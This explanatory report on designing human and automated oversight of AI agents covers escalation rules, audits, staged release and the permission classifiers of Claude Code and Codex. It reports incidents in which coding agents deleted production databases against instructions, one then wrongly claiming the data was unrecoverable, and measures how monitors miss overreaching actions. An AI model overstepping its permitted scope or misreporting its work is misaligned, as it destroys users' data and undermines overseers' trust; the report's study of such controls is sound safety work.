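| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead closed the average gap. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close it, even though each was also told to fix problems anywhere in the system. Having agents review each other's work didn't close it either, even with instructions to look for safety problems. This supports giving one agent both responsibility for safety and the power to act on it.

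The result was much weaker for the news recommender. A safety lead alone made no clear difference, and adding the document closed only about two-thirds of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained little of the gap on that task. All the agents were Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

The safety lead and the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop each ran on the same model as the agents they worked with, but the safety lead was more successful. This may be because a single agent was already fairly cautious on the sepsis task, so the safety lead only had to restore that caution. The shopkeeper had been too generous when it worked alone, and a second copy of the model had no better judgement to add.

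If the retailer uses one agent to read claims, another to check deliveries and a third to pay refunds, it should make one of them responsible for getting the whole refund right and give that agent the power to hold the payment. The internal auditor would still have to monitor the result.

### Disputed labels, drift and empty tables

The table is useful only if people can agree which column a case belongs in. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* notes that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances. Stopping a machine may be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous during a time-sensitive process. Likewise, a $90 refund is small, but the fortieth $90 refund to the same address might be part of a large fraud.

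People may also disagree about whose risk counts. Sebastian and colleagues define risk by its effects on the company. By this measure, wrongly suspecting one customer of fraud is usually low-risk, but the customer could lose the refund and the account. A department that wants to work faster also has a reason to call its decisions low-risk. The retailer can give the right to settle these disagreements to someone who doesn't benefit from a lower risk label. Until they are settled, it can apply the stricter column, though this will make some customers wait longer.

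A label can become outdated too. One New Zealand's marketing teams first used agents to draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. Sebastian and colleagues say this moves the work from exploratory to strategic and raises new questions about who should govern it.

Even if everyone agrees on the labels, practice can drift from the written rights. Holmström warns that software design often shifts authority. If an employee can send an agent's draft with one click on the screen where it appears, the agent's recommendation can become the company's action with little thought from anyone. At the retailer, someone might raise the $100 limit for the Christmas rush and forget to lower it in January. Holmström recommends reapproving an agent's authority after any change to its model, instructions or data, or to the company's policy. Manufacturing Today adds that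 authority should shrink automatically if conditions change or the agent becomes less reliable.

The retailer can also compare the table with its records. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) proposes using decision logs to estimate who holds authority in practice, but presents this as a research agenda, not a validated method. Measuring practice on a large scale is at least possible. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an AI model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged who made each meaningful decision. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. But these percentages don't show which decisions mattered most, and a choice attributed to a person from the transcript may be one that the agent talked them into.

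A table of decision rights can also become a formality, just as a signature can. The finance director appears in six cells of the retailer's table but might never think about any of them. For each right, the retailer should ask when its holder last used it and what they knew at the time. Some rights need to be rehearsed. For example, an employee could halt the agent on a quiet morning to see whether payments stop and how long that takes.

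This kind of empty control is easier to detect than an inattentive approval because the table contains specific claims that someone can check. If the internal auditor is supposed to sample small refunds every month, the chief executive can ask to see last month's sample. If there isn't one, nobody is controlling those refunds, since no person approves them individually.

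## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Under the retailer's table of decision rights, refunds over $100 go to a person and software approves smaller ones. A dollar limit is easy to enforce, but it only roughly identifies the refunds that need a person. A $150 refund for a parcel the courier admits losing is almost certainly right, while a $90 refund supported by a photograph from someone else's claim is probably wrong. If the retailer can estimate how likely each proposal is to be wrong, it can decide which are worth a reviewer's time.

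### The escalation rule

Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a person. As with reviewing every refund, it pays when the loss a reviewer can expect to prevent is larger than the cost of the review plus the expected cost of a wrongful rejection. The only difference is that p is now the probability that this particular proposal is wrong, rather than the share of all proposals that are. Solving the earlier inequality, p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × w × D, for p gives a threshold:

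p > (k + w × D) / (c × L + w × D)

With the cost figures given earlier for the retailer, the top of the fraction is $1.50. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the bottom is $120.30, so a person should review any refund with more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the bottom is $27.50 and the threshold rises to about 5.5%. A less effective reviewer should therefore review fewer cases, although many managers would respond to missed errors by ordering more review.

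The threshold also depends on how much a wrong payment costs. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the threshold is about 12% for a $20 loss and about 0.12% for a $2,000 loss. A retailer that escalates refunds based only on the agent's confidence, regardless of the amount, will waste its reviewer's time on small refunds and miss some large ones.

The automated check flags 40 of the day's 1,000 proposals, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The table shows what the retailer gains, compared with no review, when a person reviews each group.

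| Refunds reviewed | Wrong ones among them | Daily gain at a 60% catch rate | Daily gain at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | $906 | −$950 |
| The 40 flagged | 16 | $1,865 | $380 |
| The other 960 | 4 | −$959 | −$1,330 |

Reviewing only the flagged refunds roughly doubles the gain from a good reviewer and makes even a poor one worth paying.

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but reviewers catch less as they tire, so each extra case lowers the catch rate on later ones. Turan counted letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times worse than bothering the reviewer with a safe one. Under that weighting, escalating almost everything scored best when Turan ignored fatigue. With fatigue included, the safest share to escalate was 64% for a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews and 72% for one who lasted twice as long.

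### Learning to defer

The escalation rule requires an estimate of p for each case, and a constant catch rate describes most reviewers poorly. Learning to defer trains a model to decide which cases to pass to a person, using data on how well people handle each kind of case. The model passes on a case if the expected loss from its own mistakes is higher than the expected loss from the person's mistakes plus the cost of the person's time.

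Learning to defer differs from passing on every case in which the model has low confidence. Suppose the refund agent is 70% confident in its decision on each of two claims. One depends on a blurred photograph, which employees judge correctly 65% of the time. The other depends on a long letter about a neighbour who took the parcel in, which employees judge correctly 95% of the time. A simple confidence threshold treats the two claims alike. A model that has learned to defer decides the photograph claim itself, since a person would do no better, and passes the letter claim to an employee.

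To train such a model, the retailer needs past cases with the employees' decisions and the right answers. Turan notes that most research on learning to defer assumes the person's accuracy never changes. The FALCON method accounts for fatigue, and DeCCaF limits how many cases each person receives. Neither change would help if the data came from employees who decided refunds every day and the current staff are out of practice.

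Reviewers can also disagree about the right answers. Turan had an AI model stand in for three kinds of human reviewer and label 125 coding actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. A model trained on one reviewer's labels would learn that reviewer's tolerance for risk. Refunds are easier to label, because the retailer can often find out later whether a parcel arrived.

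Any such system also depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often errors occur, so that about 1% of the refunds it gives a 1% chance of error turn out to be wrong. Suppose the agent gives a 1% chance of error to 100 refunds with forged photographs, but ten are wrong. Because 1% is below the 1.2% threshold, nobody reviews any of the 100, and the retailer loses $2,000. Reviewing them would have gained it about $1,050. The opposite mistake costs less. If the agent gives a 5% chance of error to 100 refunds when only 0.2% of such refunds are wrong, the needless reviews cost about $126.

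Overconfidence is also harder to discover, because the cases it affects never reach a person. The retailer can correct it by sampling past refunds, grouping them by the agent's stated confidence, and replacing each stated figure with the share of that group the agent got right. The sample must include refunds that nobody reviewed at the time. This works only while new cases resemble old ones, so it will fail if fraudsters learn to make better forgeries. It can also hide overconfidence about one kind of refund if the agent is too cautious about another.

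### One radiologist or two

The best evidence for selecting cases this way comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

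| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If workload means the number of readings, about 12% of examinations in the AI group had two readers.

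Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it showed that, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

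The rates in the table imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of nearly 80, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early might save lives, or it might lead doctors to treat some that would never have caused harm, and two years of data on interval cancers isn't enough to determine which.

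The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing who gets a second reader and how much came from pointing out suspicious areas. Still, it is strong evidence that an organisation can remove much of its human review without catching less, provided it removes the right reviews. The retailer's figures suggest the same. Having a second person read everything the first one approved would lower the retailer's daily gain by about $500. Having the second person read only the flagged refunds that the first approved, about 30 a day, would raise the gain by about $725, assuming that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

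### Giving each case to the AI or to a person

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, however low its score. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested a sharper division, in which the AI decides some cases alone and people decide the rest. An earlier medical diagnosis experiment by Agarwal and other co-authors had found that people were sometimes more accurate when they didn't see the AI's prediction, which raises the question of whether a person and an AI should work on the same case at all.

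The newer experiment used fact-checking. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They also saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. Agarwal and colleagues had calibrated these estimates by sorting the model's raw scores into 200 groups and using the share of true statements in each group as the probability.

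People who saw the AI's estimate on every statement were right 73.5% of the time, while always following the AI would have been right 73.3% of the time. When the AI put the probability at 50%, no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time, but when it was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate the best way to divide the work. The AI decides alone when its estimated probability is below 33% or above 69%, and a person decides the rest.

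| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% |

They then tested all of these except full automation on new participants. The results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions, and the two arrangements that divided the cases did best. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases, since showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain ones added only 0.3 points. If that holds for refunds, the retailer could have reviewers decide the uncertain cases without seeing the agent's proposal, which would remove the anchoring and lose very little of the benefit.

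These participants gave the AI too little weight, unlike the physicians who followed a failing AI in the heart-sound trial. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. Participants trusted the AI about as much as its accuracy warranted, but 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain. Both experiments suggest that people are poor at judging when to overrule an AI.

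The experiment counted every mistake equally. Automating confident cases would look less attractive where one kind of mistake is much worse than another, which is probably why a radiologist should still read low-scoring mammograms. Suppose missing a cancer is 10,000 times as bad as having a radiologist do one more reading, and a radiologist catches 70% of cancers. Ignoring false alarms, a reading is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above one in 7,000.

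The division of cases between people and AI also has to change as AI improves. For the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. People would receive a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, yet overall accuracy would be barely higher than if the AI decided them all.

### Committing in advance to follow the AI

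In the arrangements described so far, software decides which cases a person reviews. Many workplaces instead let people choose, and they look closely at whatever seems difficult. If Himmelreich is right that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, they can't choose reliably, which is why he wants them to commit in advance to deferring to the AI. He also makes the bolder claim that if they don't, a third party may make that commitment for them. For example, a hospital could require its doctors to accept the AI's answer on certain scans.

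The fact-checking experiment partly supports the argument, since participants would have done better to follow the AI whenever it was confident. But it also counts against always deferring, which gave 73.3% accuracy, nearly two points less than letting people decide the statements the AI was uncertain about. People's inability to recognise hard cases is a good reason to have something else select them, but people may still have something to contribute once those cases are selected.

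Software can make the same mistake. An overconfident agent treats a hard case as easy, and an employee who has promised to defer can't correct it. Some judges also improved on an algorithm's advice when they overrode it, and requiring everyone to defer would lose those improvements in order to prevent other judges' mistakes. An organisation with good records could allow overrides only from people who improve on the algorithm's advice.

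Another difficulty is that deferring to whoever is more often right doesn't always minimize the harm from mistakes. The retailer's employee, for example, should still reject refunds that look wrong, even though the agent is more accurate overall. Himmelreich's argument works best where the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful and the AI has proved accurate on difficult cases, not just on average.

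A hospital that requires its doctors to defer to an AI system has made the decision itself, so it should answer for the results. It also can't waive a patient's interest in having someone consider their circumstances.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar limit on human judgement. It considers people who choose which cases to delegate to an AI but treat cases alike if they can't see a relevant difference between them. An employee might hand the agent every claim about a late parcel, including the few that involve fraud, because they all look routine. Better information would help this employee, but a promise to defer would only make the handover permanent.

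### Auditing the cases nobody reviews

Once the AI decides some cases alone, the organisation has to find out how often those decisions are wrong. The escalated cases can't show this, because they are the ones that looked suspicious. The retailer needs people to check a random sample of the refunds that the AI decided alone.

Suppose an auditor examines 100 of them and finds no errors. The true error rate might still be above zero. If each refund has probability p of being wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are sound is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 3% this is just under 5%, so an error rate above 3% would produce such a clean sample less than one time in 20. In general, if n cases contain no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately

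3 / n

If an auditor checks 500 cases and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%. The retailer wants to know that the error rate among its unreviewed refunds is below the 1.2% escalation threshold. To establish this, the auditor must check about 240 refunds if none has an error, or about 380 if one does.

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, the limit for 100 apparently clean cases is nearly 5%. If the auditor catches 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, it is about 22%. An audit should therefore be slower and more independent than an ordinary review. The auditor could spend ten minutes on each refund, call the courier, and reach a decision before seeing the agent's. At the reviewer's hourly pay, auditing 100 refunds this way would cost $600. Doing so every week would still cost far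 less than reviewing all the refunds that the check didn't flag.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A new AI system has no record of unreviewed decisions to sample. Staged release therefore starts with a person approving every case and relaxes that requirement as evidence accumulates. Utah is using this approach in a one-year pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the system can choose only from pre-approved treatments that are applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) adds that the system refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

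ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
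| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate is probably below 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. These results are reassuring about common reactions but not rare ones, since a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients. Acne creams seldom do serious harm, so samples of this size may be enough for them, but would be much too small for a drug that can kill.

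The agreement target is weaker than it looks. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the company just meets the target, but the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. A disagreement also isn't necessarily an error, since two good dermatologists may prefer different creams. More importantly, the physicians are approving prescriptions the AI has already written, so high agreement could reflect good proposals or inattentive reviewers, as with Claude Code's permission prompts. Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. The company would learn more by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, or by planting a few unsuitable prescriptions and blocking them from reaching anyone.

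An earlier pilot in Utah lets an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the first 250 contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2%, compared with 3% for Nolla's first 100. Renewing a prescription is easier than writing the first one, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. Reviewing more cases still makes sense, because Doctronic's list includes drugs for diabetes and depression, where a mistake can be more serious.

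The pilot assigns some decision rights well. The state has to agree that the company is ready for the next stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Every party must sign any change to the safety protocol. However, the contract can relax only state law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

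### When to return to full review

A staged release should also be reversible. The Utah pilot has published conditions for loosening review, and an organisation needs equally specific conditions for tightening it. It should write them before the system goes live, because a department that has got used to working faster will explain away a month of bad results.

After one serious harm, a person should go back to approving every similar case until someone knows the cause. A change to the model, its instructions or the data it uses should also bring back approval, since the earlier audits tested a different system. A change in the cases is easier to miss. If the retailer starts selling furniture, the agent's record on clothing refunds is of little use for judging how it will handle furniture claims, so those should start at the first stage.

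For ordinary errors, the retailer can set a threshold for the number an audit finds. Suppose 0.4% of unreviewed refunds are normally wrong and the auditor samples 100 a week. Three or more errors in one sample would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so three is a reasonable threshold. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the first sample would have an 88% chance of reaching it. If the rate rose only to 2%, the chance would be 32% a week, so the retailer should also add up its results over several weeks.

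The share of cases that the agent escalates is another useful signal, and the retailer can check it every day at no cost. A sudden rise may mean that the agent is seeing unfamiliar claims. A sudden fall could mean that the agent has improved or become overconfident, and the retailer can find out which only through an audit. The retailer should also investigate if several reviewers start disagreeing with the agent in the same week.

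Returning to full review helps only if enough people are available to do it. A retailer that normally reviews 40 refunds a day needs 80 minutes of an employee's time. Reviewing all 1,000 at the same pace takes more than 33 hours, or about four full-time employees, and they will be out of practice. If the retailer can't find enough reviewers, it should pause the agent's payments instead of asking one person to approve a refund every 29 seconds.

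## Limits set in advance instead of approval for each action

An organisation with too few reviewers can also ask people to set limits once, instead of approving each action, and have software apply those limits to every action that follows. The retailer already does this for small refunds. The finance director approved the $100 limit, and the payment software enforces it. Luo and Leon-Garcia call a complete set of such limits a "behavioral envelope". They want software outside the agent to enforce it, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's self-restraint.

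### Instructions and enforced permissions

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software-development platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it manually.

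Lemkin had in effect asked for a checkpoint, but it existed only as text for the model to read, and the agent's database connection still let it delete everything. Replit apps at the time used one database for both testing and live customer data, according to SaaStr, the site of Lemkin's business community. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the two "to prevent this categorically", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database and gives the agent a read-only copy of the live data. If the agent ignored another freeze, it could ruin the test data but not the customers' records. The separation wouldn't stop a person from publishing faulty code that the agent wrote.

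Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions affect what the agent tries to do and permission rules determine what the software allows. Claude Code's automated check considers boundaries stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that these can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. It recommends a permission rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

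Many instructions don't translate easily into permissions. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public Claude Code instruction files and found 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% matched a built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. Software can block the command in "Never run npm publish", but "Never put customer secrets in logs" requires a judgement about what counts as a secret. Developers can enforce some of the remaining rules with extra code, such as a program that scans for passwords. The search found only about two-thirds of the eligible rules.

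The retailer's payment software can easily enforce "never refund more than the customer paid" but not "never pay a dishonest claim", so a retailer with good permissions may still want a person or an AI to check some refunds.

### What each limit can and can't do

Each kind of limit fixes a different decision right in advance and leaves some harm possible.

| Limit | Decision right it fixes | Example at the retailer | Harm it can't prevent |
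|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | What the agent may carry out | The agent can read orders but can't change prices | Bad use of the permissions it has |
| Spending cap | How much the agent may spend without approval | Payments stop when the day's refunds reach $80,000 | Mistakes that add up to less than the cap |
| Isolated environment | Where the agent may act | The agent tests a new refund policy on a copy of the database | Errors that people later copy into the live system |
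| Reversible actions | Who can undo the agent's work | An employee can restore a closed customer account | Harm before the reversal, and leaks of private data |
| Delay before an irreversible action | Who can stop it, and for how long | Large refunds leave the bank after 24 hours | Mistakes that nobody notices in time |
| Approval of the plan | Who approves the goal and method | A manager approves refunds for parcels lost in a storm | Mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan |
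| A required second person | Who must agree before the action | Raising the spending cap takes two signatures | Mistakes that both people miss |

A spending cap limits the damage on the worst day but does little about ordinary mistakes. Suppose the retailer's refunds normally total $60,000 a day. If a fault makes the agent refund every order, a daily cap of $80,000 stops the payments once they reach that total. But the cap doesn't stop the 20 wrong refunds on a normal day, which cost $4,000. Once the agent reaches the cap, honest customers also have to wait for their refunds.

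A delay can protect an organisation when its other limits have failed. In 2026 an AI agent deleted a production database at Railway, a cloud-hosting company, using an access token it had found on a developer's machine. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the database belonged to PocketOS, a business. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, says the company recovered the database. Railway (2026) then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

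The token worked across the customer's whole account. A token that covered only a test environment would have prevented the deletion, whereas the new 48-hour delay gives someone a chance to reverse it. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, the delay ends on Sunday, before most employees return to work. A delay on deletions also doesn't stop an agent from sending customer data to the wrong person.

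Approving a plan limits the agent less than it may appear to. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can investigate but normally can't edit the user's source code until the user approves its plan. The user then chooses between approving each edit and letting the agent continue in auto mode, and that choice determines which later actions need approval. A manager who approves the storm refunds should therefore also cap their total and limit them to orders from that week.

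In auto mode, Claude Code blocks the agent by default from merging a code change that no human has approved, and from approving its own change. This resembles a rule that a second person must sign off. It guarantees that a person approved the change, but not that they read it.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode combines preset limits with an automated check by a second AI model, called a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its purpose as catching dangerous actions that the user didn't intend, while the rest run without a prompt. It treats actions in three ways:

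- **Always allowed.** The agent can read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, without a check. Users can usually reverse such edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Users can also allow particular commands.
- **Automatically checked.** Most other commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. By default it blocks actions such as deploying software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and changing shared infrastructure.
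- **Never approved.** The classifier's rules tell it never to approve sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Users can clear some blocks in the middle group, but only with a specific request. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Administrators can add rules, which developers can't override, that block an action before it reaches the classifier. They can also require a person's approval for particular commands while auto mode handles everything else.

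The retailer could sort refunds similarly. It could let the agent refund up to $100 to the customer's original card whenever the courier confirms that the parcel is lost. A classifier could check less certain claims, and the payment software could refuse any refund to an account that didn't pay for the order.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so they can't influence the classifier to approve an action, and withholds tool results because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. Without this information, the classifier may be unable to identify whose job would be cancelled when the agent proposes cancelling one by number. Even so, in Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreaching actions when it was also given the explanations and tool results.

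When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

### How often the check is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about anything the first blocked and can allow it after all. In March 2026 Anthropic reported these error rates:

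| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongful blocks from about one action in 12 to one in 250, but it also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. A bank might prefer the stricter first stage for a few kinds of payment, where it would rather block some legitimate payments than let a dangerous one through.

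The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the plausible range is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

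Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from May and June 2026 and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored 7 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10, where level 7 includes deleting rows from a production database.

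The comparison is observational. Users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work on live systems, which would raise the harm rate for manual approval even if auto mode prevented no harm.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer. Serious harm would then turn up in about 6.3 manual sessions per 10,000 and 7.2 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't report the share of sessions it flagged. Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting harm across all their sessions would give a much better answer.

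### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on isolation. It works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits. If automatic review is on, a separate AI agent reviews these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

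*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

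A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is good. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on invented cases of overreach, and it refused 90.3% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's check caught, because Anthropic used real cases, which may have been harder or easier to catch.

The Codex reviewer receives some of the evidence that Anthropic withholds, including the results of the agent's tools, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. A user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

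The reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. If the agent deletes the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to edit, nobody reviews the deletion. The sandbox limits the damage to that folder, so an organisation has to decide carefully what to put there.

### When nobody has stated the limit

An automated check can enforce a limit only if it can determine what the limit is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* with three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They gave the agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and made the requests deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without telling it to leave other people's files alone.

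The checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. Yang and colleagues then reran each check on the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the limits.

| Check | Overreach missed, vague request | Overreach missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
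| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke rules that were neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so the checks weren't simply failing to apply the rules. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs.

The samples were small, with 24 overreaching actions for Claude Code, and each check was tested only on its own agent's actions, so the table isn't a ranking. The tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, and the added sentences were complete and correct, which real instructions often aren't. Still, the result suggests that an organisation may gain more by writing clear limits than by buying a better checker. Someone at the retailer has to write down which customers' records the agent may change, and needs the right to decide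 that.

### Objections to automatic limits

The checker may share the agent's blind spots. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Code and its checker both used Claude models, Codex and its checker both used GPT models, and Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. A shared misunderstanding could lead the agent to propose a harmful action and the checker to approve it. Separating the two jobs still has some value, because the agent's job is to finish the task, while the checker only has to judge one action.

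A stronger model doesn't necessarily help. Given the original vague requests, a stronger model missed 82 of 84 overreaching actions for Codex, while the usual model missed 77. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second-stage review and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more permitted actions. Missing information explains these results better than shared blind spots do, although both could contribute. Where ordinary permission rules apply, they avoid both problems because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

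People don't reliably fill the gap either, since Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

Vendors also strongly influence these limits. Anthropic wrote the default rules, including one that lets the agent upload ordinary changes to a project's main branch. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default, and it has since extended this to new interactive sessions on every plan. At OpenAI, the user is still the default reviewer and has to choose automatic review. Anthropic benefits when its agents do more work without stopping, so an organisation shouldn't assume that the vendor's defaults suit its own risks.

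Organisations can change most of these defaults, but they have to know which changes are binding. A developer's exception can override some of the rules an administrator gives the classifier, but not the administrator's outright prohibitions. If the retailer's finance director has the right to set a limit, the retailer should enforce it with a prohibition that developers can't change, and recheck it after software updates.

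Users may also lose track of the work, because auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, and an agent can run for hours. When repeated blocks return control to users, they may have to judge an unfamiliar action in the middle of a task they haven't followed. This is a disadvantage compared with careful manual approval, but a smaller one compared with how people actually use permission prompts, since someone who approves 97% of them may not be following the work either. Users reject plans much more often than permission prompts, so reviewing the plan and the finished work may be a better use of their attention.

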